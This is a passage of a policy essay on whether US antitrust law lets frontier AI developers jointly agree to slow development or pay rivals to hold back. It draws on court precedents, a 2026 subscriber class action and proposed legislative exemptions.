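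Share prices are weak evidence of whether a slowdown is meant to improve safety or protect profits. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after the leading developers called for a slowdown. Investors who expected a profitable cartel would probably have bid up its members' shares, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet publicly traded. Chip suppliers would lose sales from a slowdown either way.

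### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

An agreement that treats all developers alike can also harm customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, which means that they do not consider the justification.

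Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it that way, the labs could not defend the pause by arguing that the products were dangerous.

Safety might not be a defence under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not justify a restraint by arguing otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the harm could be catastrophic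 and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers.

The law firm Holland & Knight stresses that an agreement's antitrust risk depends heavily on its form. Developers that agree to slow down together face much more risk than those that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. Felstead draws similar distinctions among the versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pausing agreement risks being illegal per se. A shared auditor with a separate contract with each developer is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

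The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause believable to rivals are also the best evidence a plaintiff could have that the rivals made an agreement. A vague, unenforceable understanding would be harder to prove in court but less useful to a laggard deciding whether to trust the leader.

Some lawyers consider the danger exaggerated. The Indian Express reports that antitrust experts think existing doctrines allow companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophe, and that several cited an official statement permitting them to share information about cybersecurity. That is a good argument for letting Anthropic warn OpenAI about an attack, but a weaker one for letting both agree to train smaller models. Even a developer that would eventually win in court could first face years of litigation, claims for triple damages, and suits from state governments, which can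 sue even if the federal authorities do not.

### Payments between competitors

Paying a rival to hold back is probably riskier than agreeing to hold back together. *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) concerned two companies that had competed to prepare law graduates for Georgia's bar examination. In 1980 one of them, HBJ, gave the other, BRG, an exclusive licence to use its materials and brand name in Georgia. HBJ agreed not to compete in Georgia, and BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ elsewhere. BRG paid HBJ $100 per student and 40% of revenues over $350. The price of BRG's course rose from $150 to more than $400.

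The Supreme Court found the agreement unlawful on its face, even though BRG had never competed outside Georgia. Companies may not divide up markets that they might otherwise enter.

The arrangement resembled the bargains in the race models. One company shared its materials, money changed hands, and each stayed out of the other's territory. Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain reserves the frontier of AI research for the leader. States can make such a bargain without fear of the Sherman Act, but if two American companies signed it, the agreement itself might be all a plaintiff needed to prove a violation.

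*FTC v. Actavis* (2013) is a little more lenient. Solvay held a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and sued Actavis and other companies that planned to sell cheaper copies. In the settlement, Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors, but the FTC argued that the services were worth little and that Solvay was paying a competitor to stay out of the market.

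The Supreme Court held that courts should judge such payments under the rule of reason rather than presume them all illegal. A court should consider the payment's size relative to the cost of the litigation it avoids, whether it pays for real services, and whether the parties have another convincing explanation for it. An AI leader would be in a weaker position than Solvay, because it has no patent that might lawfully keep rivals out of frontier research.

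Here the law conflicts with the economics in the earlier sections. In one example, the leader paid 16 to stop a laggard that valued racing at 15. Suppose the safety precautions would cost the laggard 4. The leader could plausibly describe 4 of the payment as help with those costs. The other 12 compensates the laggard for giving up its chance to compete. A court would probably object to that part, but the laggard would refuse the deal without it.

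Giving rivals shares in the leader raises the same legal problems. The Clayton Act, another antitrust law, forbids acquisitions of shares that may substantially lessen competition. In the earlier example, owning half of the leader gave the laggard less reason to win the race, so the added safety came from the loss of competition.

Payments for real work at a fair price are much safer. A leader could hire a laggard to test its models, or pay it for safety research that both would use. These payments would help a struggling laggard survive, but they could not be large enough to compensate it for giving up a serious chance of winning.

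### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI). They filed the case in federal court in the Northern District of California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money.

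The plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement largely in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. They also cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several developers. The statement acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

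According to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

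The plaintiffs will still have to prove that an agreement existed. Executives who endorse the same idea on the same day may each be deciding alone, and courts have long held that similar conduct is not enough to prove a conspiracy. Lehane's remark that three of the companies had been in contact for weeks may help the plaintiffs more than the public statements, but companies can discuss safety without agreeing on a speed. Anthropic's later training delay and 14-day wait are also weak evidence, since it presented both as its own decisions.

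SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. A judge has since refused to separate the company from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That decision did not address whether the four companies broke the law.

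Developers also face a lawsuit for failing to slow down. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* describes a case that four nonprofits filed in a California state court in November against the same four companies and Meta. The nonprofits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. If they won, the developers would be obeying a court order instead of a private agreement, so the subscribers' objection would not apply.

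### Which legal routes allow concessions

Developers already have some protection from antitrust liability when they do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture. If the venture notifies the government, its members risk paying only actual damages, not triple. The leader could use such a venture to share safety tests with laggards and pay more than an equal share of the costs. But the Act generally does not protect a promise to limit research outside the venture, and a pause would require such a promise. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial.

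A similar law protects organisations that write technical standards, provided their procedures are open and balance the interests of those affected. This could favour laggards, because a body such as the planned Standards Authority would have a better claim to protection if it gave smaller developers a real say. However, the law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so three founders could still be liable if they used the organisation to agree on a slower pace.

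Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information. According to NDTV Profit, it would cover loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. One unnamed source said Congress had folded the bill into its annual defence legislation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year, but neither account describes it as law. The exemption would let one developer warn the others that a model had failed a test, but would not let them agree to stop or pay anyone for stopping.

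Even this modest exemption has opponents. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

The Justice Department and the FTC could help without waiting for Congress. They have opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on how competitors may collaborate, and Felstead suggests using it to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Developers would then know what the agencies were likely to prosecute. Subscribers could still sue, however, and Ferguson's remarks give little reason to expect generous terms.

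Informal government support gives even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies defended their scheme to prop up prices on the grounds that officials had known about it and approved it. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. The White House accord therefore could not have legalised a coordinated slowdown, even if its signatories had agreed to one.

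A law that made every frontier developer stop at a given danger level would avoid the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a narrower bill that, according to Reuters, would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules of this kind.

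Putting shared rules into legislation doesn't by itself prevent them from raising rivals' costs. Antitrust law generally lets companies lobby for laws that hurt their competitors, so it would give Gomez little help against a badly designed statute. He would have to persuade Congress to write the concessions into the statute.

| Route | What developers could do together | Concessions it could allow |
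|---|---|---|
| Joint research law | Study safety and design tests | Shared safety tools and research costs |
| Standards law | Write common standards through an open body | Votes for smaller developers |
| Banks and Schiff's bill | Exchange warnings | Information about dangers |
| Agency guidance | Depends on the text | Possibly help with safety costs |
| Compulsory rules | Obey the same limits | Lighter duties, grants or access, if the law provides them |
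| Exemption for supervised agreements | Agree on a pace | Payments or shared technology, if Congress includes them |

Only the last two routes could safely include a large payment to a laggard for giving up dangerous research. Congress has authorised similar payments in fishing, where too many boats were chasing too few fish. In 2003 the US government bought out 91 vessels from the Pacific groundfish fishery for about $46 million, mostly with a loan that the remaining fishers had to repay from their catch. If those fishers had privately paid their competitors to leave, they might have broken the law.

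Congress could similarly charge large AI developers a levy and use the money to cover smaller developers' testing costs, or to compensate a developer that gave up a dangerous line of research.
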